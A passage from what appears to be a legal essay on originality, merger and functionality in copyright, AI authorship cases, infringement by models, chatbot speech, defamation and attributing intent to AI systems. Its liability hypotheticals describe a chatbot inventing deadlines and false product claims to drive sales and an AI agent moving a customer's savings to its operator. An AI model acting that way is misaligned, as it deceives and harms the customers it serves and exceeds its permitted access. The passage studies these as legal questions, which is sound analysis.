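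The trial judge ruled that merger applied because Java's rules require anyone who wants a command with the same name and function to write the same declaration. The Federal Circuit reversed this in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, holding that merger depends on the options open to Sun when it wrote the code, not those open to Google when it copied the code. Sun's developers could have named the command "Math.maximum" or "Arith.larger" instead of "Math.max", and the library would have worked just as well.

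The court thought three core packages might be different. If Sun's developers could write them in only a few ways while keeping to the Java language, idea and expression may have merged there from the start. Google hadn't argued this, so the court didn't decide it.

It also rejected the argument that the declarations were only short phrases, which copyright normally doesn't cover. The court pointed out that the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* is also a string of short phrases, and that protection depends on whether the author combined them creatively.

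The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 2021. The justices assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the whole library, and held that Google's copying was fair use, which is lawful even when the material is copyrighted. They therefore neither confirmed nor overturned the Federal Circuit's rule about timing.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the filter at the time of the alleged copying, so expression can lose protection once it has become an industry standard. The paper cites the Supreme Court's decision on Java as support, but that decision can't establish the point, since the justices only assumed that the code was copyrightable. The Federal Circuit's timing makes more sense for finding choices, because even if millions of people later adopt a name, that doesn't change whether the person who invented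 it had other names to choose from.

The rule also separates inventing an expression from using it. Sun's developers could have given "max" many other names, but a programmer or language model that calls the function today has to write `Math.max`. Language models learn from existing text, so many of their expressions were likewise fixed by someone else's earlier choice. The fact that an expression once had alternatives doesn't show that the model had any.

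### Two tests of functionality

Courts use the word "functional" for two different findings. Under one test, a court looks for alternatives and calls a feature functional if nobody could have achieved the same result in another way. Under the other, it looks for the reason behind the feature and calls it functional if it is there because of what it does, even if other designs would have done the same thing.

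The Federal Circuit mostly applied the first test to Java. An earlier court had applied it to Apple's operating system, which it protected because other programs could perform the same function. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), another appeals court rejected this approach. Lotus had arranged commands such as "Copy", "Print" and "Quit" in more than 50 menus of its spreadsheet program. The court accepted that Lotus's developers had made some expressive choices and could have designed the menus differently. It held that this didn't matter, because people used the commands to operate the program. The Supreme Court split equally on the appeal, which left the decision standing without settling the law.

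The second test is clearest in the law of trade dress, which protects the look of a product when customers recognise the maker by it. *TrafFix Devices, Inc. v. Marketing Displays, Inc.* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned temporary road signs that stand on two springs so that the wind doesn't blow them over. After the patents on this mechanism expired, the manufacturer claimed the springs as trade dress to stop a competitor from copying them. The Court held that the two springs were functional because they made the sign resist the wind. It added that once a design is functional, courts need not speculate about other possible designs, so it didn't matter that three or four springs might also have worked.

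If courts asked only whether alternatives existed, one company could register every workable shape of a part and shut out its competitors without meeting the conditions for a patent. Cabay shows that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave this reason for looking beyond alternatives in a case about registered designs. Like merger, the functionality rule protects competition and isn't meant to detect choices.

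Neither test establishes whether a feature was chosen. The existence of alternatives shows that the designer could have done something else, but not that she considered it. A functional explanation rules out mere whim, but not deliberate choice. An engineer who tests one, two and three springs and then selects two has chosen deliberately, and the law denies her trade dress protection because her reason was functional.

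### Free and creative choices in European law

European courts require a work to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices, and not every choice qualifies. In 2011 the CJEU held that football matches are not works, because the rules of the game leave no room for creative freedom for the purposes of copyright. A striker chooses where to shoot, but that choice does not make the match her intellectual creation.

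The CJEU applied the requirement to a functional object in 2020, in a case about the Brompton folding bicycle. The Court decided that copyright can cover a shape that is partly necessary for a technical result, provided that the designer made free and creative choices in it. It isn't enough that the designer could have used another shape. A shape is also unoriginal if the constraints leave room "so limited that the idea and its expression become indissociable". Cabay argues convincingly that this brings the broader version of the American merger doctrine into European law. That version applies when there are a handful of options as well as when there is only one. He thinks two or three options would probably not be enough for originality but finds no general threshold.

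In December 2025, the Court went further in two joined cases, *Mio/Konektra*, about dining tables and a modular shelving system. According to the CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), choices dictated by technical or other constraints are not free and creative, and free choices are not creative unless they bear the imprint of the author's personality by giving the object a unique appearance. A judge may not presume creativity from the absence of constraint. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring the judge to "seek out and identify" the creative choices in the object's shape. European law therefore requires both that alternatives existed and that the author chose creatively among them.

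In the Mio/konektra judgment, the CJEU also stated that the author's intentions "lie within the realm of ideas" (quoted in Rosati (2025), *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*), and that copyright protects them only as far as the author has expressed them in the work. A court may consider these intentions, but they are neither necessary nor decisive. Rosati concludes that it doesn't matter whether somebody felt like a great artist or was fully incapacitated while creating the work, as long as the work reflects free and creative choices.

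It is hard to see how a choice could reflect someone's personality if nothing in that person's mind mattered. The Court answers that a judge must be able to find the choices in the object itself. That makes sense for a right that competitors have to respect, since they can examine a table but not the designer's thoughts, but it also means that a finding of originality is not a finding about what anyone intended. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* objects that a judge who looks only at the result may miss how it was made, especially if the designer used AI, and that evidence about the creative process isn't always evidence about intentions. For example, a series of sketches can show which shapes a designer rejected even if she never explained why.

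According to the same blog post, judges must assess originality by the circumstances in which the object was designed, regardless of later events. The CJEU therefore agrees with the Federal Circuit on timing.

*Mio/Konektra* also weakens an argument that Cabay made before the judgment. He proposed that a person's choices in working with a generative AI system shouldn't count as original if the system could equally have made them. A machine can go through thousands of variants in minutes, and he feared that one company might claim them all. The CJEU has since held that the mere possibility of a similar creation can't justify refusing protection. An idea that permits only five expressions also differs from one that permits a million, even if a machine can list the million quickly.

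A ruling of 19 March 2026 considered whether editing a text under tight constraints involves creative choice. Dan Slușanschi, a Romanian professor, had edited Prince Dimitrie Cantemir's Latin history of the Ottoman court from an early eighteenth-century manuscript, correcting words, filling gaps and adding notes. Two institutions reprinted his edition, and his heirs sued. According to *Originality in Thin Spaces* (Diaconiță, 2026), the institutions argued that he had made no creative choices, because Latin has precise rules and an editor's whole task is to find the words closest to what the original author intended, never to substitute his own.

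This argument resembles the claim that a system trained to predict other people's words can't make choices of its own. The CJEU didn't accept it as a general rule for editors. An editor's expertise may influence which word he selects without removing his creative freedom, and he also makes choices in the edition's structure and notes. The Court left it to the Romanian judges to decide whether rules and constraints had dictated this edition. The reasoning doesn't transfer directly to a language model, because nobody doubted that Slușanschi could weigh one reading against another. The only dispute was whether the task had left him room to do so.

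Diaconiță draws the line between some discretion and no possibility of choice. On his reading, an editor who uses his own judgement to choose among several plausible Latin words has in principle made a free and creative choice. That goes too far if it means any selection between options is enough. *Brompton* excludes cases with very little room for choice, and *Mio/Konektra* excludes free choices without a personal imprint. But Diaconiță is right that limited room for choice doesn't weaken protection. The Court held that once an edition qualifies as a work, the extent of its protection doesn't depend on how much freedom the editor had. American courts, by contrast, speak of "thin" protection for works with little original expression, which Haviv and colleagues describe as protection only against nearly identical copies.

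### A sort call, a contract clause and a poem

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a line of Python code that sorts a list of names, a contract clause that makes French law apply, and a couplet about a hungry man. The table shows the result each test would probably give if a person had written the chatbot's answers.

| Output | Other ways to express the same idea | Did function dictate the wording? | Free and creative choices? |
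|---|---|---|---|
| `names.sort()` | One or two | Yes | No |
| "This agreement is governed by the law of France" | Perhaps a dozen, few in common use | Largely | Probably not |
| The couplet with the starving rabbit | Very many | No | Probably |

The programmer could also have written `sorted(names)`, but that makes a new list, while `names.sort()` reorders the existing one, so even this decision depends on what the program needs. She could have written her own sorting procedure in twenty lines, but it would be longer and normally slower, and a court following *Altai* would say that efficiency had ruled it out. Whoever named the command could have called it "arrange", but the programmer now has to use the existing name.

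The tests for functionality can give different answers about the contract clause. A lawyer could write either "French law governs this agreement" or "This agreement shall be governed by and construed in accordance with the laws of France". But she has a practical reason to use familiar wording, since judges have interpreted it before and an unusual phrase might lead them to think that the parties meant something else. A court that only counted alternatives might hesitate to call the wording functional, whereas one that asked why she chose it would find the reason in its legal effect. *Morrissey* suggests that an American court would probably refuse protection anyway, because a few people could otherwise claim all the usual versions. A long contract may still be original in how its author selected and arranged the clauses.

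Few phrases rhyme with "grab it", which limits how the couplet can end. But the writer could have ended the line with "habit", compared the man to a different animal or changed the first line to allow other rhymes. No court would protect the word "rabbit" by itself. The CJEU looks for originality in the choice, sequence and combination of words, and a judge might find it here in the idea of carrying the carrot over into the comparison, as far as the words express it. The result isn't certain because the couplet is so short.

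### What entropy adds

In court, experts usually testify about alternatives, or a party invents a few examples such as "Arith.larger". A language model assigns probabilities to the alternatives, which makes it possible to measure how open the wording was. The formula for entropy with two options extends to any number of them:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a model could word the contract clause in four ways. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is

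$$H = 4 \times 0.25 \times \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If one wording has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, it is

$$H = 0.97 \times 0.044 + 3 \times 0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. That is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. A count of the options would be the same in both cases, although in the second the model nearly always uses the same wording. Entropy partly reflects *Altai*'s point that many options may exist in theory but very few in practice.

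For merger, one has to hold the idea constant. Suppose a model writes "the law of France" half the time and "the law of Spain" the other half, and otherwise always uses the same words. The entropy is 1 bit, but all of it comes from what the clause provides and none from how the model words it. If every wording expresses exactly one idea, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{idea})$$

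Merger concerns the second part, which is zero here. Calculating it requires first deciding which outputs express the same idea, and courts have always had trouble with that decision. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary between idea and expression, and that nobody ever could.

Even a perfect calculation would measure the available variation, not creative choice. One reason is that the variation depends on the sampler's temperature, and raising the temperature doesn't make anyone more creative. In the uneven example, raising it from 1 to 2 increases the entropy from 0.24 to about 1.15 bits, and greedy decoding reduces the entropy to zero, although the network computes the same scores in all three cases.

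High entropy can also come from noise. Twenty letters drawn at random from the alphabet express nothing, but they have about 94 bits of entropy, far more than a choice among four clauses.

Conversely, low entropy doesn't show that the author had no alternative. After "It was the best of times", a language model will almost certainly continue with Dickens's next phrase, because the training data contains it so often. The entropy at that point is close to zero, but Dickens could have continued in many other ways. The Federal Circuit's rule concerns the options open to the author at the time of writing, which the model's probabilities for its own next words don't measure.

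Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, nevertheless propose using generative models to measure originality. They argue that the law already gives a combination of words, shapes or sounds less protection if it is common in existing works. Models learn such patterns from enormous collections and tend to reproduce the common ones. A combination that a model treats as generic would therefore get a lower originality score than a rare one. The scores could help judges decide how far a copyright extends, the Copyright Office handle registrations and companies negotiate licences.

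This could improve how courts assess the contract clause. A judge who has read fifty contracts may not know whether a phrase is standard, while a model trained on far more can supply evidence. But the proposal measures how unusual an expression is, and unusual expressions include typing errors and random strings. It also risks penalising success, since an original phrase will look generic once thousands of people quote it. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that expression can become generic over time, but this fits poorly with a rule that assesses a work as of the moment of its creation. In Europe, a score could at most be one piece of evidence, because the CJEU doesn't treat the likelihood of a similar independent creation as decisive.

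### Why an unforced text need not be an intended one

When a judge finds that nothing dictated an author's words and concludes that the author chose them, the conclusion relies on the undisputed assumption that the author is a person who can choose. Without that assumption, the finding doesn't establish intent. If someone throws dice to arrange magnetic words on a refrigerator, the words could have come out differently and no function dictated them, but nobody intended the resulting sentence. The legal tests can't settle whether a language model can choose, because they assume an author who can.

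The doctrines can still rule out some bad arguments. `names.sort()` is not evidence that a model has a style of its own, because anything that writes working Python would produce much the same line. The couplet could have been written differently, so it may reflect a choice.

A lack of creative choice in words does not show a lack of intent behind them. The two springs under the road sign were unprotected because they kept it standing in the wind, and that function is also the best evidence of what the inventor meant them to do. A fraudster who sends the message "Your account has been suspended" uses a stock phrase that no court would find original, but intends every recipient to believe it.

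## Whose choices and intent courts find behind machine output

When a machine produces a text or a picture, courts usually look for a person behind it, such as the user who typed a request or the company that trained the model. What they must find depends on the area of law. Authorship requires creative choices, copyright infringement requires only that the person caused a copy to be made, and fraud requires intent to deceive.

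### A machine named as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the copyright and named the machine as the only author. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, and lost in a district court in 2023. In 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

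The judges had to decide what "author" means in the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and on this point the court remarked that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything". It concluded that these provisions together make sense only if authors are human, but it didn't treat any one of them as a requirement for authorship. A childless person can be an author, for example, and so could married women in the nineteenth century, although the law barred them from owning copyrights.

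The decision didn't depend on the remark about minds or on any finding about intent. The court needed no evidence about how the Creativity Machine worked, because Thaler had named it as the sole author and it plainly wasn't human. The judges accepted that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives. They mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, whose intelligence is comparable to a human's, and left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office. On their reading, Data couldn't be an author under the present Act even if he chose the words of his poems carefully.

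The court also cited the final report of a commission that Congress created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. The commission called the computer "an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. The court used this as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. The description would be poor evidence about a modern language model, whose developers often can't predict what it will write.

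Thaler argued that he should own the copyright as the machine's employer, since the Act allows an employer to be "considered the author" of what an employee creates. The court replied that this rule transfers authorship from the person who created the work, so a person must first have created it. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, finds it hard to see why other artificial entities couldn't be authors if corporations can. The court's answer works as a reading of the statute, because a company's copyright begins with a human employee's work.

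Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court didn't consider this argument because he had given it up earlier in the case. It also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That ended his case, but it doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court's reasoning.

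### Why prompts usually give too little control

Most people who use AI claim to be the author of its output. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed this claim in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), explains that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Writing prompts is not enough to meet this condition, but users can meet it by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying a work of their own that remains perceptible in it.

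IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reports that the Office based this conclusion on "current generally available technology" and noted that even experts have limited ability to predict what particular models will do. The National Law Review quotes the Office's comparison of revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

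The Office illustrates what it means by control with a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user determines the subject and style, but the system determines the rhyme scheme and the words of each line. By this standard, the person who asked Claude to complete the couplet about the carrot wouldn't be the author of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". She would be the author if she had written the line herself and asked only for a spelling check.

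Jason Allen is testing this position in court. In 2022 he used Midjourney, a program that generates images from text, to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times, selected an image and then edited it. The Office was willing to register his edits if he excluded the part Midjourney generated, but he refused and sued. The case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, was still awaiting a decision in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

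The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting a painting. It uses other people's prompts to show how little a prompt determines the image. Someone had asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several of the four resulting images showed high ears, one bunny was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney warns in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

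Allen's selection was surely a choice in the ordinary sense, since he had reasons for preferring one image to the others. But selecting a finished image settles much less than making it. If each of his 624 prompts produced four images, he had 2,496 candidates. Selecting one of them supplies at most

$$\log_2 2496 \approx 11.3 \text{ bits}$$

of information, roughly what one could convey by answering eleven yes-or-no questions. A detailed picture can vary in far more ways than that. His prompts added information too, but he refused to disclose them, so the Office couldn't compare the last one with the image it produced.

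The comparison with a camera helps Allen more. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had arranged the pose, costume and light. Photographers can also capture things by accident, and a commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* observes that unintended features can become part of a work because copyright has no intent requirement. Allen therefore has to show that he determined enough of the details, not that he intended every one. The Office's examples suggest that this would be hard with the version of Midjourney he used.

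The Office concedes that Allen's case doesn't concern newer systems that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. With Midjourney, he could only accept or reject a whole image, and nothing in the record indicates that his first 623 prompts affected how the program processed the next. A chatbot keeps the earlier conversation in its input. A user can tell it to keep three lines of a poem, replace the fourth and end on "rabbit", and after twenty such instructions she may have determined much of the wording.

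### The Beijing Internet Court credits the user

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu*. Li had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used it without his permission to illustrate a poem and removed the watermark. The court held that the picture reflected Li's own intellectual effort, recognised him as the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

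The judges found Li's choices in how he made the picture. He had selected and ordered the prompts, including many that specified what to leave out. He had also set the technical parameters, and he kept adjusting them and the wording until the picture suited him. The court treated the model as a tool and said that it couldn't be an author under Chinese law. The judges also didn't credit the model's developers, who had made a tool without any plan for this picture.

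Li's case differs from Allen's in a way that may matter, because Li could keep the random seed, which determines the starting noise, fixed while he changed something else. If he altered one setting and the woman's expression changed, he could see what that setting did and use it again. That is closer to adjusting a camera than to re-rolling dice. But he didn't specify most of the lines and colours either, so the Beijing court demanded less control than the Copyright Office does. One court's decision doesn't settle how much a user in China has to contribute.

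Lemley sees a more general problem, which is that protecting only the user's contribution means protecting the prompt but not the output, although copyright has always rewarded people for expressing ideas rather than for having them. The system does most of the work that copyright usually rewards, and nobody is rewarded for it. That may be awkward for copyright, but it also shows that a court can deny the user authorship without finding that no selection went into the words.

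### Who makes an infringing copy

A chatbot may also reproduce someone else's text. In the United States, a person can infringe copyright directly without knowing the material is protected. But most courts require volitional conduct, meaning the defendant must have done something that directly caused the copy. The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). In that case, an internet provider's computers had automatically copied messages posted by a user. The court held that there must be "some element of volition or causation", and that merely operating a system others use to copy isn't enough.

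An appeals court applied the volition requirement to a remote video recorder in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Customers selected television programmes, and the cable company's computers stored the copies. The court held that the customer, not the company, made each copy. It contrasted asking an employee to make a copy with commanding a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". So "volition" here doesn't mean intent to infringe. The Ninth Circuit later described the requirement as a matter of causation, and kept it even after a 2014 Supreme Court decision held a television streaming company directly liable.

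The old cases are hard to apply to language models. If a user asks for the full lyrics of a named song, she resembles the customer who selects a programme, and a court might hold that she made the copy. But if she asks for a verse about a birthday and receives a copyrighted one, she has selected only the subject. The developer didn't select that verse either. It chose the training data and method, and it operates the model, but that may or may not be enough to make the developer the direct cause of the copy.

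On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held the developer responsible for a model's output, rather than users, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, a German organisation that licenses music rights, sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, with some errors, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and that users were responsible for what they generated.

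The court rejected both arguments. It held that the models' weights contained the lyrics in a form that simple prompts could recover, and that this already counted as reproduction. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because the company had selected the training data and had designed, trained and operated the models. The users' prompts were too simple to have determined the words. The judgment could still be appealed, and the court didn't decide who would be responsible if a user had worked hard to extract a text that the model would not normally produce.

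The Munich court and the US Copyright Office both hold that a person who types a short prompt doesn't determine the words of the output, although one decided a claim of infringement and the other a claim to authorship. The Munich court didn't have to find that OpenAI wanted the lyrics to appear, and the company certainly had no interest in that. It also didn't matter whether the model chose them.

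### Speech without a settled speaker

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whose expression a chatbot's words are. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made them, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the public's right to receive it.

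In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and films, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought they hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way.

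She drew on an opinion that Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett suggested that it may matter whether people decide what a platform removes or leave the decision to an AI system. If a company tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", and the model determines what that means, it's less clear that a human has made an expressive choice about any particular post. Similarly, a chatbot developer may intend its product to be friendly, or to play a character from a television series, without having chosen any of the chatbot's sentences.

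Conway's ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. She didn't hold that chatbot output can never be speech, and she didn't examine how the model selected its words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Even if the output has no speaker, readers may have their own right to receive it. They can have an interest in text that nobody intended, so that right could protect some output without a court having to decide whether the model meant it.

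### Fault when nobody knew of the falsehood

In May 2025 a Georgia state court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

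The court ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT's output to him had included a warning that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms included a warning about errors. It also found that Walters hadn't suffered any harm for which he could recover damages. He had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show what American law calls actual malice, which is knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is.

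Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl did, so nobody there knew it was false. Walters argued that the company knew ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and released it anyway. The court answered that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. It also found no evidence of negligence, given the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors.

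A plaintiff suing a newspaper looks for actual malice in the people responsible for publishing the story. The court likewise looked for it in the people at OpenAI, and found nobody who had known the accusation was false. It didn't ask whether ChatGPT's activations represented the accusation as false, and Walters had no claim against ChatGPT. The result might be different if OpenAI learned of a particular falsehood and did nothing, because someone at the company would then know the statement was false.

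### Looking to the programmer

Singapore's highest court addressed a machine's state of mind more directly in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded with its own software. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's system left the exchange without current prices, and Quoine's program began to close other customers' positions at whatever price it could get. B2C2's software was set to respond to missing prices by offering one ether for ten bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. In seven trades it sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

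Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 had known it. But only programs had taken part in the trades. The court held that the relevant knowledge was what Maxime Boonen, the programmer of B2C2's software, knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. Boonen had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 when there were too few orders to calculate a proper one. He hadn't expected another trader to accept it by mistake, so the trades stood.

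One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority considered what a real person actually thought, but this approach can reward a programmer for not thinking ahead. Mance's approach avoids this problem but relies on knowledge that nobody had at the time.

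The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to. It left open how to treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own. But looking to the programmer's thoughts worked here because Boonen had written the rule that set the price, not because the programs were deterministic. A language model can also be run deterministically, yet no programmer decided what it would write after the carrot line, and nobody writes a comparable rule for most of its sentences.

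The approach still fits some cases. Suppose a programmer instructs a shop's chatbot to tell every customer that a sale ends tonight when it doesn't. The programmer intends to deceive, and the chatbot's state of mind is irrelevant. But if the programmer instructs it only to "sell as much as you can", and the chatbot invents the deadline, the programmer didn't intend the lie.

### Risky agents without intentions

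In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that current AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. Laws that make liability depend on intent could therefore exempt harm done through AI. As a general solution, they propose treating an AI system as an agent that acts for people and creates risks for others. Those who design, deploy and use it would be held to objective standards, under which a court considers how they should have behaved, whatever they intended.

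Under these standards, the law may require reasonable care, impose liability regardless of care, or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. They argue that the actual malice rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, and that a program can't be afraid. For copyright, they would let developers rely on fair use if the developers had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringing output.

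Reasonable care doesn't require any finding about the system's intent. Suppose a chatbot that sells furniture has a million conversations a year and makes a false claim in one of every thousand. If each false claim costs a customer $200, the expected loss is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \$200 = \$200{,}000$$

Suppose a $50,000 checking program would stop half of these claims. It would prevent $100,000 of losses, so on a standard economic test of negligence the company should install it. Under a negligence rule, customers who hear the remaining 500 false claims would then get nothing if the company had no other sensible precaution to take. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them too.

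The proposal deals well with *Walters* because it would have courts examine how OpenAI designed and tested its product, instead of searching for an employee who knew about a particular sentence. Walters might still lose, because the court found no negligence and no harm. But the worry behind the malice rule remains even if a program can't be afraid, because developers have free-speech interests of their own, and strict rules might lead them to make chatbots that refuse to discuss any living person.

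### Where the law requires actual intent

Objective standards are harder to apply when intent makes the act wrong. Suppose the furniture chatbot tells a customer that a sofa is fireproof, and nobody at the company knows it is doing this.

| Claim | What has to be proved | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a promise about the goods | The claim was part of the bargain and was false | The company is liable |
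| Negligent misrepresentation | The company failed to take reasonable care | Depends on its testing and safeguards |
| Civil fraud | Somebody knew the claim was false, or didn't care, and meant the customer to rely on it | Probably no liability |
| Criminal fraud | Somebody intended to defraud | No conviction |

If a human salesman had told the same lie to earn a commission, American courts could often hold the company liable for his fraud even if his managers knew nothing. Replacing him with a chatbot removes the only person who intended to deceive. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI system should not lighten anyone's duty. Under their standards, the customer can get her money back, but those standards don't make the company's conduct fraud, which can carry punitive damages and prison sentences.

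Attempted crimes make the difference clearer. Suppose an AI agent with access to a customer's bank account starts a transfer of her savings to the company that runs it, but the bank blocks the transfer. She has lost nothing, so a negligence claim would normally fail. A human employee who did this could be guilty of attempted theft, but attempt requires an intent to commit the crime, so the offence doesn't apply if no person intended the transfer. A legislature could still create a separate offence of running a dangerous system and punish the company under that.

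American prosecutors can't fill this gap by relying on a presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes such an intent, because the prosecution has to prove it. The presumption also treats foreseeing a result as if it were the same as intending it. A developer who knows that one answer in a thousand will be false foresees false answers, but has usually spent money trying to prevent them.

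A criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages has all the intent the law requires, just as he would if he sent them through an unsuspecting messenger. A manager who learns that a chatbot lies and keeps it running because sales have risen may also be guilty. The gap in attributing intent is therefore limited to cases in which the system pursues a harmful result that no person wanted or knew about.

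### The case for ascribing intent to the system

For those cases, a court could ascribe the intent to the AI system and hold the company liable, as it does with an employee, without making the system a defendant. Courts already attribute employees' knowledge and purposes to corporations, which have no minds apart from the people in them. Because courts can't observe intent, they infer it from what people do. If the furniture chatbot changed its story whenever a customer raised a doubt, and always in a way that helped the sale, a jury would call the same conduct by a salesman deliberate.

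The law may not need a machine to be conscious to attribute intent to it. In a 2019 essay on volition in copyright that Lemley cites, Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer distinguish what a mental state feels like from the function it performs. They argue that which of these matters depends on why a legal rule mentions the mental state. A rule against fraud partly protects customers from agents that adapt their falsehoods to each listener, and a system could do this without feeling anything. A rule that expresses moral condemnation is harder to apply to a machine, because condemnation seems to require someone who could understand it.

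The comparison with employees also has a weakness, because a company's liability for a salesman's fraud builds on a wrong that he committed and could have avoided. If the chatbot's false claims are only errors, ascribing intent to it would treat an accident as fraud and punish a careful company for something nobody did deliberately. To ascribe intent, a court would need evidence that the system distinguished true claims from false ones and made the false ones because they served a goal. Objective standards are safer without that evidence. Such evidence would make a reasonable case for ascribing intent in civil claims, where the company mainly pays for the harm, but it wouldn't justify imprisoning an engineer who didn't know about the false claims.

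### A legal status is not a finding about choice

The Copyright Office writes that "the technology will decide the rhyming pattern" of a poem. The law firm Linklaters, in *Copyrightability of AI generated materials and US copyright law*, says the Office denies protection when an AI system "makes expressive choices". The Office's objection is that a human didn't make those choices, so anyone who cites its refusals as proof that a model makes no choices has misread them. These phrases don't prove that models choose, though, because lawyers often use "decide" loosely.

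The law often separates legal status from the ability to choose. In England, a nine-year-old cannot be convicted of theft, even one who chose to take the sweets and waited until the shopkeeper looked away. A corporation can own copyrights and be a defendant, but nobody infers that it has a mind of its own. Courts grant or withhold legal status for reasons such as who can pay, who will respond to a penalty and what a legislature meant by a word.

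Thaler would therefore have lost even if he had proved that the Creativity Machine compared ten compositions and rejected nine for good reasons. Walters would have needed to show that someone at OpenAI knew or should have known the statement was false, regardless of what researchers found inside the model.

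## Experiments that look for planning inside models

Courts can decide most cases without looking inside a model, but whether a model chooses its words depends partly on what happens inside it. List's account of control requires an internal state that forms before an action and makes the difference to it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", such a state would be a representation of "rabbit" that formed before the line began and shaped the words leading up to "rabbit".

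### The rabbit couplet

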